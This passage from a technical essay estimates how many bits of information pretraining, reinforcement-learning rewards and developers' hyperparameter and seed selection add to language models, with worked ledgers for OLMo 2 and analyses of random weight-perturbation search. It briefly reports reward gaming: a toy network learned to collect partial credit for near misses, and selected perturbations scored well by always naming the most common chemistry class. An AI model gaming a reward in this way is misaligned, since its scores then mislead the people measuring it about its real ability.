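If, for example, β = 0.3 and the excess is 0.1 bits after 15 trillion tokens, the area is about 640 billion bits. That is five times the size of a file holding 8 billion 16-bit weights, so most of it can't be information in the finished model.

Slow learning is one reason for the overestimate. Suppose a text consists of one letter repeated, either all A or all B. The first letter shows which it is, so there is only 1 bit to learn. But a model that keeps giving A and B equal probability for 100 letters has a loss of 1 bit on each, so the area under the loss curve is 100 bits.

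Finzi and colleagues state that the method isn't rigorous. Each of the two message lengths is only an upper limit on the information it represents, so their difference is neither an upper nor a lower limit. They also use a stricter method, in which a "student" model trains on text generated by a "teacher" model. Each step adds the KL divergence between the two models' predictions to the code length, which leaves out the noise in a particular text. This method produces an actual code for the student, but it usually takes two to ten times as long. The area under the loss curve was typically several times larger than the stricter estimate, although the two mostly ranked datasets in a similar order.

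With the stricter method, the researchers trained models of up to 160 million parameters on text, chess games and small images. In each case, the model learned only a tiny fraction of the total information in the data. Text had the most learnable structure. The images had the most information overall, but more than 99% of it was random detail.

Finzi and colleagues also use AlphaZero to show the limits of counting incoming bits. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, learned from games against itself, not human games. Its code and the rules of the games are short, so in standard information theory the trained weights contain almost no information beyond them. Yet the weights take up megabytes, and the program plays better than any human. Finzi and colleagues conclude that, for an observer with limited computing power, computation can create information. Training can therefore produce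 a lot of useful structure from few outside bits.

### One bit per rewarded attempt

Many developers continue training with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and gradient updates make high-scoring behavior more likely. One attempt is called an episode. If the score is only pass or fail and a share *p* of attempts pass, the average information in a reward is its entropy:

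entropy of the reward = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

A pass/fail result provides exactly 1 bit on average at a pass rate of 50%, which is the maximum, and about 0.08 bits at 1%. At the 1% rate, a success provides 6.6 bits but occurs only about once in a hundred attempts. Each failure provides 0.014 bits because the model was almost sure to fail.

The information that rewards can put into the weights is at most this entropy times the number of episodes. Once we fix the starting weights, the tasks and the random numbers used in training, the final weights depend only on the rewards, so the ceiling on feedback bits applies here too, with rewards in place of test results.

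Supervised learning, by contrast, gives the model the correct answer. Suppose the answer is a single token to which the model gives a probability of one in 100,000. The token provides 16.6 bits, while a reward for one guess provides 0.00018 bits on average. If the model gives the right token a probability of 1%, the figures are 6.6 and 0.08 bits, and at 50% both are 1 bit. On average, a reward for one guess can't provide more information than the correct answer does, because anyone who knows the answer can work out whether the guess was right.

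*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a post on a personal blog, shows the difference in a small experiment. A simple network had to memorize one number between 1 and *N*. When it was given the number as a training example, it needed two episodes regardless of *N*. When it was given only a right-or-wrong reward, it needed 129 episodes for *N* = 100 and 599 for *N* = 500. Identifying one number in 100 takes 6.6 bits, and 129 rewards at 0.08 bits each supply about 10 bits, so the entropy formula predicts roughly the right number of episodes.

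The blogger also tried a reward that told the network how close its guess was. This reward could carry more than one bit, but the network needed 7,004 episodes for *N* = 10 and did not succeed within the 10,000-episode limit for larger ranges. According to the blogger, it had learned to collect partial credit for near misses. A follow-up with language models failed because almost none of the runs learned the task, so the result is limited to a toy problem.

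Ord compares pretraining and reinforcement learning per token, since the cost of training depends on the number of tokens a model processes. He estimates that a reasoning model writes more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a reward, so it gains less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses a million tokens per attempt, which would give less than one millionth of a bit per token. Pretraining offers up to 16 bits per token at the start and about 3 for most of the run. Overall, Ord estimates that a model gains 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour from reinforcement learning than from pretraining.

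Ord warns that these are upper limits and that a model may learn less from either kind of training. If developers give partial credit, a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few.

### Small adapters are enough for reinforcement learning

If rewards supply so little information, a model should need very little room to store it. The company Thinking Machines tested this in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones, called an adapter. For each weight matrix *W*, the model uses

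*W*′ = *W* + γ*BA*

where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. The rank is the number of columns in *B*, and it determines how many weights the adapter has. At rank 1, the smallest possible, an adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 has about 3 million parameters.

One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. If adapter weights can store 3.6 bits each, a rank-1 adapter can hold about 11 million bits, more than 30 times as many. As expected, rank-1 adapters reached the same accuracy as training all the weights, within noise.

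The actual number of reward bits was probably below 320,000, since the model didn't pass exactly half of its attempts. The training method also subtracts the average reward for all attempts at a problem from each attempt's reward. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, the difference is zero and those rewards have no effect on the weights.

Adapters behaved differently in supervised learning. When the dataset was too large for a low-rank adapter, learning slowed at a point that depended on the rank. High-rank adapters matched full training on moderately sized datasets. This contrast is better evidence than the reinforcement-learning result alone, because it shows that a small adapter can run out of capacity when the training data contain more to learn.

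Thinking Machines also applied the calculation to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, so its 5.3 million episodes provided at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result but didn't try it. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to a library of training tools, repeats the estimate of one bit per episode as a reason to use small adapters.

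These experiments also had an outer loop, in which Thinking Machines tried a range of learning rates for every condition and compared the best results. The best learning rate for adapters was about ten times higher than for full training, so without this search, a badly chosen rate could have made adapters look worse.

### Learning from 13 numbers

The rank-1 adapter had far more capacity than it needed. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest update that still works. Their method changes each of the model's weight matrices only along its strongest directions. Fixed random matrices determine how each trained number affects the weights, and many layers can share the same numbers, so the whole update can be as small as a single number.

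They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 school math word problems. The model made four attempts at each problem on each of three passes, for a total of 90,000 episodes. They also trained it by supervised learning on worked solutions, with updates of the same size.

| Numbers trained | Size of the update (bits) | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised learning |
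|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 208 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 1,920 | 95% | 84% |

Reinforcement learning changed only thirteen 16-bit numbers, so it can't have put more than 208 bits (26 bytes) into the model. At pass rates between 76% and 91%, 90,000 rewards contain between 39,000 and 72,000 bits. The task therefore needed less than 1% of the information available from the rewards, and the ceiling of one bit per episode greatly overstates what this training had to add.

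The size of the improvement is less certain. Another table in the paper lists the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K and a smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, at 76.0%. That table covers training on harder problems, and its baseline scores come from a different study, so the prompt or scoring may have differed. If 88.2% is the right starting point, the 13 numbers raised the score by about 3 percentage points instead of 15.

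Average accuracy on six harder sets of mathematics problems was 40.3% before training, 50.1% after training only 13 numbers and 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion weights. The 13 numbers, which total 208 bits, produced about two thirds of the improvement from full training, though the 40.3% and 55.2% figures again come from the other study.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best performance, which fits this explanation. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. Models from Meta's Llama family barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers and reached 85% with about 500. All the tests were in mathematics, and the researchers don't claim that such small updates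 would work in other fields.

For each size of update, the researchers tried seven learning rates and kept the one with the best average over three seeds. This choice adds up to 2.8 bits of outer-loop selection. It doesn't raise the 208-bit limit, because training with any of the learning rates still produces one setting of the same 13 numbers. The researchers also tested smaller models to decide how many directions to keep in each matrix. The 208 bits don't include that choice, because it determines which models the 13 numbers can produce.

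If many of the 2²⁰⁸ possible settings work about as well, even random search near the pretrained weights could find one with far fewer than 208 bits of selection.

### Few bits, but aimed at the task

The low ceilings seem hard to reconcile with how well reinforcement learning works. In the 13-number experiment, supervised learning did worse than reinforcement learning despite getting more bits per token. The main objection to these comparisons is that they ignore what the bits are about. The very few bits in a reward are about whether the model completed the task, while most of the bits in pretraining are about other things, such as which of two equally good words a writer used.

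Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues explain their supervised result similarly. A worked solution contains the method as well as the wording, the layout and the order of the steps. Nothing in the training data marks which of these matter, so a small update has to use its capacity on all of them. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on many solutions along with their rewards. Features that help to solve the problem tend to occur with high rewards, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out over many attempts.

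This objection accepts the original argument's point that reward bits are scarce. They can make a large difference when the model is already close to solving the task, but they can't replace pretraining. An untrained model that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a particular ten-token answer once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. In practice every attempt would fail, so the rewards would give the updates no information. Pretraining has to raise the pass rate first, which it can do because it provides information about every token.

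Ord proposes a compatible hypothesis, which he doesn't test. He suggests that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks developers choose, while pretraining made them better at thousands of things nobody had in mind. If he is right, bits per token are a better guide to how broadly a model improves than to how much it improves on one task.

The bits a model gets from a reward help with the intended task only as far as the reward measures success at it. In the number-guessing experiment, the more detailed reward gave credit for near misses, and the network learned to produce them.

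### Orders of magnitude

The table compares these estimates with a log-count of 10 to 15 bits, which corresponds to choosing one of roughly 1,000 to 33,000 candidates. The first four rows are for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Quantity | Bits | Kind of figure | Comparable with a log-count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise in the training data, at 3 bits per token | 45 trillion | Ceiling on what the model can learn from the text | No, most of it is noise in the text |
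| Area under the loss curve, with the illustrative values above | 640 billion | Rough estimate, neither a ceiling nor a floor | No, it also depends on how slowly the model learns |
| File size at 16 bits per weight | 128 billion | Ceiling on what the weights can hold | No, it includes unused capacity and traces of the random starting weights |
| Storage capacity, at 0.8 to 3.8 bits per parameter | 6 to 31 billion | Extrapolation from small models | No, it measures room for memorized data |
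| Rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million | Ceiling | Yes, as a ceiling |
| Rewards in the Thinking Machines experiment | 320,000 | Ceiling | Yes, as a ceiling |
| Update of 13 numbers | 208 | Ceiling | Yes, as a ceiling |
| One choice among 1,000 to 33,000 candidates | 10 to 15 | Ceiling | – |

The last four rows are comparable because each limits how many different models the process could have produced from a given starting point. A 15-bit choice is about 7% of the 13-number update and 0.005% of the ceiling for the Thinking Machines experiment. A project involves many such choices, so its outer-loop total can be well above 15 bits.

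Dividing 15 bits by the 45 trillion in the first row doesn't give the outer loop's share of influence on the model. The 45 trillion bits describe the text, including every arbitrary choice of words, and the 15 bits describe a choice among models that had all learned from that text.

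## A complete estimate for one project

OLMo 2 13B Instruct, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a good worked example because its developers published many of their sweeps value by value in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). If they always kept the best seed, their choices exerted at most 24.6 bits of selection by log-count. Adjusting for noisy scores lowers this to a reasonable estimate of about 8 bits, within a range of roughly 4 to 19.

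### The ledger

After pretraining, the developers trained the model briefly on selected data several times and averaged the resulting weights. They then trained it on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They ran three rounds of reinforcement learning, each starting from the best model from the previous round.

| Choice | Candidates | Log-count (bits) | KL ceiling (bits) | Basis |
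|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average three checkpoints or four | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Recorded |
| Learning rate for example answers | 5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | Recorded |
| Seed for example answers | 4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | Assumed |
| Learning rate for answer pairs | 5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | Recorded |
| Seed for answer pairs | 4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | Number assumed |
| Settings for reinforcement learning | 8 in each of 3 rounds | 9.0 | 9.0 | Recorded |
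| Seed for reinforcement learning | 4 in each of 3 rounds | 6.0 | 2.8 | Assumed |
| Total | | 24.6 | 19.2 | |

The seeds are the main uncertainty. The developers used one seed while comparing settings and "up to 4" with the final settings. They state that the highest-scoring model from the answer pairs went on to reinforcement learning, but the rule for the other seeds is an assumption. If they ran the extra seeds only to check their results, the seed lines drop to zero and the total is 14.6 bits.

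In each round of reinforcement learning, the developers compared two learning rates and four strengths of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Choosing among them adds at most 3 bits per round, whether the developers tried all eight combinations or swept one setting after the other. They chose a penalty strength of 0.1 in the first and last rounds and 0.03 in the second.

The KL ceiling is below the log-count only for seeds, because the developers picked the learning rates and penalties by hand rather than at random. Two of the five learning rates in the example-answers line differ by only 7%, so it may be fairer to count four effective candidates, or 2.0 bits.

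The ledger assumes that nobody chose among a run's checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used all seven published checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter version, including the final model. If the developers had compared seven checkpoints in each round for the 13B model, the log-count would rise by 8.4 bits, to 33.1. But if the checkpoints' scores have a correlation of 0.9, the three rounds together would add less than 3 bits. Ai2 published checkpoints, but that doesn't show that anybody compared them. The ledger also assumes that there was no release gate.

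A similar list of choices for the 32-billion-parameter model is much shorter. The developers compared five learning rates for training on example answers, ran one extra seed of the best, and compared five learning rates for training on answer pairs. With the choice between two ways of averaging, this comes to at most 6.6 bits. They report settings for reinforcement learning but no sweep. Two models from the same family can therefore differ by a factor of almost four in recorded and assumed selection.

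### The discount for noisy scores

The developers' tests on the 7B model give a rough idea of how many of these bits reflect more than noise. Three runs with identical settings had average benchmark scores of 49.59, 49.74 and 49.97, presumably because their seeds differed. A run with a lower learning rate and one more pass through the data scored 49.76, near the middle of that range. With those same settings, averaging the errors on individual tokens instead of summing them lowered the score to 48.25.

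These tests covered four distinct settings, so choosing among them is worth up to 2 bits. One of those bits is for choosing the sum over the average, which made a difference far outside the noise, but the choice behind the other bit did not.

If half the bits from settings also carry over to the 13B model, the 14.6 bits fall to 7.3. If seed scores have a correlation of 0.3 with true quality, as in the earlier example, picking the best of four seeds gives only 0.07 bits of selection for quality. Five such choices give 0.3 bits, for a total of about 7.7 bits.

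| Share of the bits from settings that survives | Correlation of seed scores with quality | Selection for quality (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| One half | 0.3 | 7.7 |
| One half | 1.0 | 11.9 |
| All | 1.0 | 19.2 |

Both inputs are guesses. Three repeated runs are too few to measure noise precisely, and noise in the later stages may differ. Running several seeds of every setting would narrow the range more than adding more settings would.

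### Separate lines for redesign and inherited methods

The developers also redesigned their training data after looking at results. To choose mathematics data, they did 19 short training runs, which they call microanneals, on the 7B model. Each run mixed one or a few sources of mathematics with general text. They judged the results mainly by the average score on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and the number correct out of 200 school mathematics problems.

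For each run, the score on 200 problems carries at most 7.7 bits and the MMLU average, reported to a tenth of a point, carries at most about 10, so the 19 runs gave at most about 335 bits of feedback. The developers probably used much less. If each run settled only whether to keep a source, the total is at most 19 bits.

One of these experiments concerned TinyGSM, a set of math problems with answers written as computer code. Adding an annotated version of the code changed the score on the 200 problems from 28.5% to 25.0%, which is within the noise. When the developers had another model rewrite the material in ordinary language, the score rose to 65.5%. Choosing between the two versions would count as only 1 bit.

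The redesign line can't be added to the 24.6 bits because its baseline is the same developers working from made-up results, while the baseline for the 24.6 bits is a blind pick from the candidates they trained. Adding them would also count some results twice. For example, scores from the first round of reinforcement learning helped the developers choose a model, and also led them to add two more rounds because the model was worse at mathematics than an earlier version. The feedback ceiling is also so loose that it would make up 93% of the combined figure and hide the better-documented choices.

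The ledger lists inherited methods without a number, because nobody has defined the pool of rival recipes from which they came. The developers followed Tülu 3, an existing recipe for the three stages after pretraining, and averaged checkpoints because earlier work had found that this helps. They replaced some inherited settings because OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than the original recipe used, and the ledger already includes the sweeps for those settings.

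### Comparison with training

The developers limited each run of reinforcement learning on the 13B model to 200,000 attempts. The reward for each attempt supplies at most one bit, so the three runs supply at most 600,000 bits. The total is lower if the runs stopped early or the results were predictable. The table uses an assumed range of 60,000 to 600,000 bits.

The number of pretraining tokens is also a range, from 4 trillion for the 7B model to 6 trillion for the largest. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* gives the 6 trillion figure.

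| Training information for the 13B model | Bits | Ratio of selection (4 to 19 bits) to this figure |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in reinforcement learning | 60,000 to 600,000 | 7 to 320 per million |
| Storage capacity of the weights | 10 to 49 billion | 0.08 to 1.8 per billion |
| Surprise in the pretraining data | 12 to 18 trillion | 0.2 to 1.6 per trillion |

As in the earlier comparison, only the ratio to rewards compares similar quantities. Even that ratio could be too low if the updates needed far fewer bits than the rewards supplied.

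### Common errors

People sometimes count combinations that nobody trained. In *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026), researchers tried to reproduce a rival training method on Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2. They list four options for the number of passes through the data, four learning rates, three batch sizes and three values of another setting, which makes 144 combinations, or 7.2 bits. But they made only 26 runs, so the correct log-count is 4.7 bits. A reader should suspect this error when a report lists ranges of settings but no number of runs. The best run scored 41.4% on programming in Rust, below the 46.2% that the model scored before this training. The researchers left the method out of their main comparison, so those 4.7 bits had no effect on the model they recommend.

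Real runs can also be the wrong thing to count. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers chose their data mixture by training many 30-million-parameter models, each on a different mixture, then fitting formulas to the results to calculate which mixture should do best. Their rule of thumb was five models per type of data, so 24 types would need 120 models. The log-count of 6.9 bits would not describe the choice, because the calculated mixture doesn't have to be one of the 120, so the experiment belongs in the redesign line.

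Ranking the same models on more benchmarks doesn't add to the total. The OLMo 2 developers used ten benchmarks and could have ranked five learning rates on each, but they still chose only one of the five, which is 2.3 bits of selection. Counting that choice once per benchmark would wrongly give 23 bits. A total that rises with every added benchmark probably contains this error.

Mixing nats and bits is easy to spot in small choices, because two candidates have a log-count of 1 bit or 0.69 nats, and four have 2 bits or 1.39 nats. If the OLMo 2 ledger gave the KL figures for seeds in nats and the other lines in bits, the total would be 17.8 instead of 19.2.

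Readers often mistake a ceiling for an estimate when it is quoted without the words "at most". Any total without a range or a discount for noise is probably a ceiling. The 24.6 bits for OLMo 2 come from exact arithmetic on partly assumed inputs, and the decimal place doesn't show how well the developers identified better models.

The estimate's most serious omission is the selection criterion. The OLMo 2 developers compared learning rates for training on answer pairs using an average that left out safety, so the 2.3 bits on that line were not selection for safety. The 13B model's safety score fell from 94.3 to 90.3 during that stage. Safety scores fell for all four model sizes, so the training itself is the likelier cause, but the choice of learning rate did nothing to counter the drop.

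The 32B model shows how much the criterion can matter. Its average score was 68.8 both before and after reinforcement learning, but its score on competition mathematics rose from 46.8 to 49.7 and its safety score fell from 91.9 to 85.9. Someone choosing between the two versions would pick the later one for mathematics and the earlier one for safety.

### What a report should state

For each choice, a report should give enough detail for a reader to recalculate the bits. The entry for one line of the OLMo 2 ledger might look like this:

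| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | Learning rate for answer pairs, 13B model |
| Candidates scored | Five values, with one seed each |
| Criterion | Average benchmark score without safety |
| What the developers kept | The setting, which they used to train new models |
| Ceiling | 2.3 bits |
| After the discount for noise | About 1.2 bits, assuming that half survives |
| Basis | Candidates recorded, discount assumed |

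Ai2 describes Olmo 3.1 Think 32B as an extension of its best reinforcement learning run, which implies a choice among several runs. Counting the bits in that choice requires the number of runs, and the amount of computing can't substitute for it. Ai2 used about 37,000 GPU-hours to compare four learning rates for training on example answers, which provides at most 2 bits of selection. It later used about 113,000 GPU-hours to continue its best reinforcement learning run, which added no selection by itself.

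The report should also state which candidate the developers selected. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* gives two values for the penalty in the final 7B model, 0.07 in a list and 0.05 in a table. The log-count is 2 bits either way, but a reader can't tell which setting the developers selected.

The total should come with its unit, a range and the assumptions that change it most. Redesign and inherited methods each need their own line, even if one has no number. A score that played no part in any choice also helps. The Olmo 3 developers set aside four benchmarks and didn't run them on the model until after its release, so those scores contain no winner's curse from the developers' own choices.

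## What a few bits of selection can change

The estimate for OLMo 2 13B Instruct was about 8 bits of selection for quality. That much selection could change a model a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how common good candidates are. If one model in 100 is much better than the rest, finding one takes log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. A team that trains 100 models has a 63% chance of getting at least one such model, and a team that trains 300 has a 95% chance. If only one model in 2¹⁰⁰ is that good, no feasible sweep will find it, because even 15 bits of selection would raise the chance to at most one in 2⁸⁵.

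A team can't tell from a run log how common good candidates are unless it has already found some. Researchers have measured this frequency in a few cases by generating networks at random and counting how many do well.

### Guessing the weights of small networks

The most direct experiment is to draw all of a network's weights at random and keep the network only if it classifies every training image correctly. Chiang and others used this method, called guess and check, in 2023. Their guessed networks did about as well on new images as networks trained by gradient descent. They concluded that this performance comes mostly from the network's design, because most weights that fit the training images also work on new ones.

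In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the experiment with 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens, producing 2,000 networks by each method. If a random network's answers were coin flips, one in 65,536 would get all 16 images right, so finding one that did would take 16 bits of selection.

| How the networks were produced | Average accuracy on new images |
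|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent from the initial weights that Chiang and others used | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent from standard initial weights | 96.3% |

Chiang and others had started gradient descent from unusually large weights. Once such a network gets every training image right, its error is close to zero and the updates nearly stop. With standard initial weights, gradient descent did far better than guessing.

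All of these networks pass the same test on the 16 training images, but their average accuracy on new images differs by up to 13 points. Networks as good as the properly trained ones must therefore be rare, even among those that fit the training images. When Peleg and Hein continued training the guessed networks by gradient descent, almost all improved.

If each guessed network's answers are like coin flips, every additional training image halves the share of networks that pass, so finding one that passes on 32 images would take about 4 billion guesses. This is why the experiments use tiny datasets with only two classes.

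### Random changes to a pretrained model

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that guessing works much better when it starts from a pretrained language model. They add a small random number to every weight, which gives a slightly different model called a perturbation, and test whether it does better than the original. Their solution density is the probability that it does:

δ(*m*) = probability that score(θ + ε) ≥ score(θ) + *m*

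Here θ is the pretrained weights, ε is the random change (normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.005 per weight in these measurements), and *m* is the required improvement.

Density grew with model size. Gan and Isola tested 500 perturbations of each of several Qwen2.5 models and counted how many did at least as well as the original, which corresponds to *m* = 0. As model size increased from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the share rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K, the school math problems, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a perturbation that doesn't lower the Countdown score thus takes 3.6 bits of selection for the smallest model and 0.7 bits for the largest.

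These percentages include perturbations that match or beat the original by luck. If a perturbation changed only which questions the model happened to get right, about half of all perturbations would do so. Much of the rise may therefore come from large models tolerating random changes better. But Gan and Isola also report that density rises with model size when they count only perturbations that improve the score by a set margin, such as 5 points.

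Pretraining is essential to this search, which scored close to zero at every size when it started from untrained weights. In a simpler experiment, Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves, then tested 1,000 perturbations of it on a straight line. Without pretraining, none of the perturbations came close to continuing the line. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, some continued it well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, so the search didn't help.

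Perturbations that improve performance on one task often reduce it on another. Gan and Isola ranked 500 perturbations on seven tasks and found that the rankings agreed less for larger models. Choosing a perturbation for its mathematics score therefore selects little or not at all for chemistry. Some of the disagreement may come from noise in the scores.

### Random search against reinforcement learning

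To turn this into a training method, Gan and Isola generate 5,000 perturbations, score each on 200 training problems and keep the best 50. For a new question, they take the most common answer from the 50 models. They compare this method with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, using what they describe as equal training compute. The table gives accuracy for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model.

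| Task | Original model | PPO | GRPO | Random search, vote of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 64.8% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.9% | 88.4% | 87.0% | 89.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 60.6% | 63.1% | 63.5% | 73.7% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 28.7% | 28.0% | 27.9% | 35.4% |
| Programming | 65.9% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 75.1% |
| Putting the sentences of a story in order | 64.0% | 64.7% | 65.8% | 64.5% |
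| Classifying chemical reactions (USPTO) | 27.2% | 40.2% | 51.0% | 43.0% |

Random search did best on five of the seven tasks, but the comparison favors it. It uses 50 answers per question, while the models trained by reinforcement learning give one, so it takes 50 times as much computing to answer each question. When Gan and Isola took a vote over 50 answers from each of those models too, the models reached about 79% on Countdown. The training budgets may also have been unequal, since by the paper's formulas and settings PPO used only about half as much computing as random search.

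Part of the improvement came from formatting. Gan and Isola examined the GSM8K answers of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model under a strict checker that rejects correct answers in the wrong format. On 19.0% of the questions, the vote only fixed the format of an answer the original model had already got right, and on another 12.3% it solved a problem the original model had got wrong. A large part of GRPO's improvement also came from formatting.

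### One member or a set of fifty

The number of bits of selection in this search depends on what the team ships. If it ships one of the 50 surviving models at random, the search applies at most log₂(5,000/50), or 6.6, bits, because each survivor passed a 1-in-100 filter.

If the team ships all 50 as a voting committee, the choice is among all possible committees. Naming 50 models in order takes 50 × log₂ 5,000 bits, but the order doesn't matter for a vote, so we subtract the logarithm of the number of orderings:

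50 × log₂ 5,000 − log₂(50!) ≈ 614 − 214 = 400 bits

As with best-of-*n*, part of this log-count describes the perturbations that were not selected. If no scores tie, the KL divergence between the selected committee and 50 perturbations drawn without regard to score is about 328 bits, or 6.6 bits per member. Scores on 200 problems often tie, which lowers the true figure.

The 400 bits limit how many different committees the search could produce, but the 6.6 bits are the better guide to how selection affects the vote. Choosing 100 of 10,000 perturbations instead of 50 of 5,000 doubles the log-count to about 800 bits, but each member has still passed only a 1-in-100 filter. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* that a large committee's vote settles on whichever answer is most common among the perturbations that pass the filter.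 After that point, extra members add bits to the count without changing the answer.

Gan and Isola also turned the committee back into a single model. They had the 50 selected models write 25,000 solutions, then trained the original model further on the solutions to harder problems. This raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GSM8K from 79.8% to 84.3%, compared with 87.1% for the committee. The single model's weights come from gradient updates as well as selection, so neither 6.6 nor 400 bits describes how it was made.

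### The same gains without changing the weights

Dufour and colleagues reproduced the large gains but dispute the explanation that the random changes had found experts near the pretrained weights. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Dufour and colleagues left the weights unchanged and added a random number to each of these scores. Each committee member has its own set of random numbers, which stays the same for every token it writes and every question it answers. For example, one member might be slightly more likely than another to write "therefore".

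They then selected and voted as before. With 5,000 candidates of each kind, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. The random output scores did better on three and worse on three. Changing the weights in only one layer also produced much of the gain. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful experts near the pretrained weights, and they tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters. But the gains Gan and Isola reported don't require such experts.

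Dufour and colleagues had the original OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answer each Countdown question 50 times, with the usual randomness in its choice of words, and took the most common answer. This vote scored 92.1% without selecting among models, while the vote of 50 selected weight perturbations scored 91.7%. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for voting without selection on this task, which made selection look essential. The results may differ because the two groups used different amounts of randomness, since voting can't help much if a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

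Voting can improve accuracy a great deal by itself. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. The most common of 50 answers is then right more than 99% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy if one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

Selection did help on USPTO, where the selected weight perturbations scored 42.6%, compared with 36.3% for voting without selection. Dufour and colleagues ran Gan and Isola's code on three sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that selection also helped weaker models on Countdown.

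| Parameters | Original model | Vote of 50 answers, no selection | Vote of 50 selected weight perturbations | Vote of 50 selected sets of output changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.3% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 12.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 12.5% | 24.9% | 33.2% | 40.4% |
| 3 billion | 13.7% | 56.1% | 53.5% | 57.1% |

Selection matters more for the two smaller models because their ordinary answers are often wrong. Filtering out the worst perturbations first makes the right answer more likely to be the most common one.

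A higher score on USPTO is weak evidence of better chemistry. The task has ten classes of reaction, and always naming the most common class scores 31.9%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 6.3% originally and 2.5% when voting without selection. With selection, both kinds of committee scored the same 31.9%, because perturbations that repeated the most common class scored well on the test and were selected.

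### How much of the gain comes from selection

On Countdown, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct improved from 66.6% to 91.7%. The search perturbed the model, selected among the perturbations and combined their answers by vote, so the 25-point gain can't all be credited to the 6.6 bits of selection per member, or to the 400 bits for the set.

Dufour and colleagues provide some evidence about each step. On 200 Countdown questions that played no part in the selection, the original model scored 67.7%, random perturbations averaged 69.4% and selected ones averaged 69.7%. Selection therefore added 0.3 points per member, less than one of the 200 questions. The best perturbation gained 11 points on the questions used to select it but only 2.4 on new ones, a clear case of the winner's curse. Most of the 25 points appeared only when the members voted.

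Even a small improvement in each member could have a larger effect in a vote, so these figures don't prove that selection was useless. The comparison with voting over ordinary answers doesn't isolate the effect of selection either, because it removes the perturbations as well. A cleaner test would measure the contribution of selection by comparing the 50 selected perturbations with 50 chosen at random, both with voting.

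Ordinary answers can't replace perturbations in such a test, because their randomness is new each time, so selecting for lucky answers on old questions doesn't improve the score on new ones. A perturbed model keeps the same weights from one question to the next, so its score on old questions can predict its score on new ones.

### How many selected perturbations remain better

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested selected perturbations one at a time, without voting. For each of 18 language models, they generated 300 perturbations at each of several noise levels and scored them on 32 GSM8K problems. They kept the best 20 at each level and tested those on 64 other problems. Keeping 20 of 300 applies at most 3.9 bits of selection to each kept perturbation, while specifying which 20 were kept takes about 103 bits.

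They called a perturbation an expert if it still wrote fluently and scored at least 10 points above the original model on the new problems (at least seven more correct answers out of 64). On average, 20% of the selected perturbations were experts, but the share was 87% for two Qwen models and at most 3% for ten of the 18 models. Some of the other perturbations may also have improved, but by less than 10 points.

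Luck accounts for some of the failures, because chance alone gives scores on 32 problems a standard deviation of up to 9 points. The definition of an expert also excludes any improvement to a model that already solves more than 90% of the problems. Even so, the same number of bits of selection produced many strong improvements in some models and almost none in others, as we would expect if good perturbations are much more common around some models than others.

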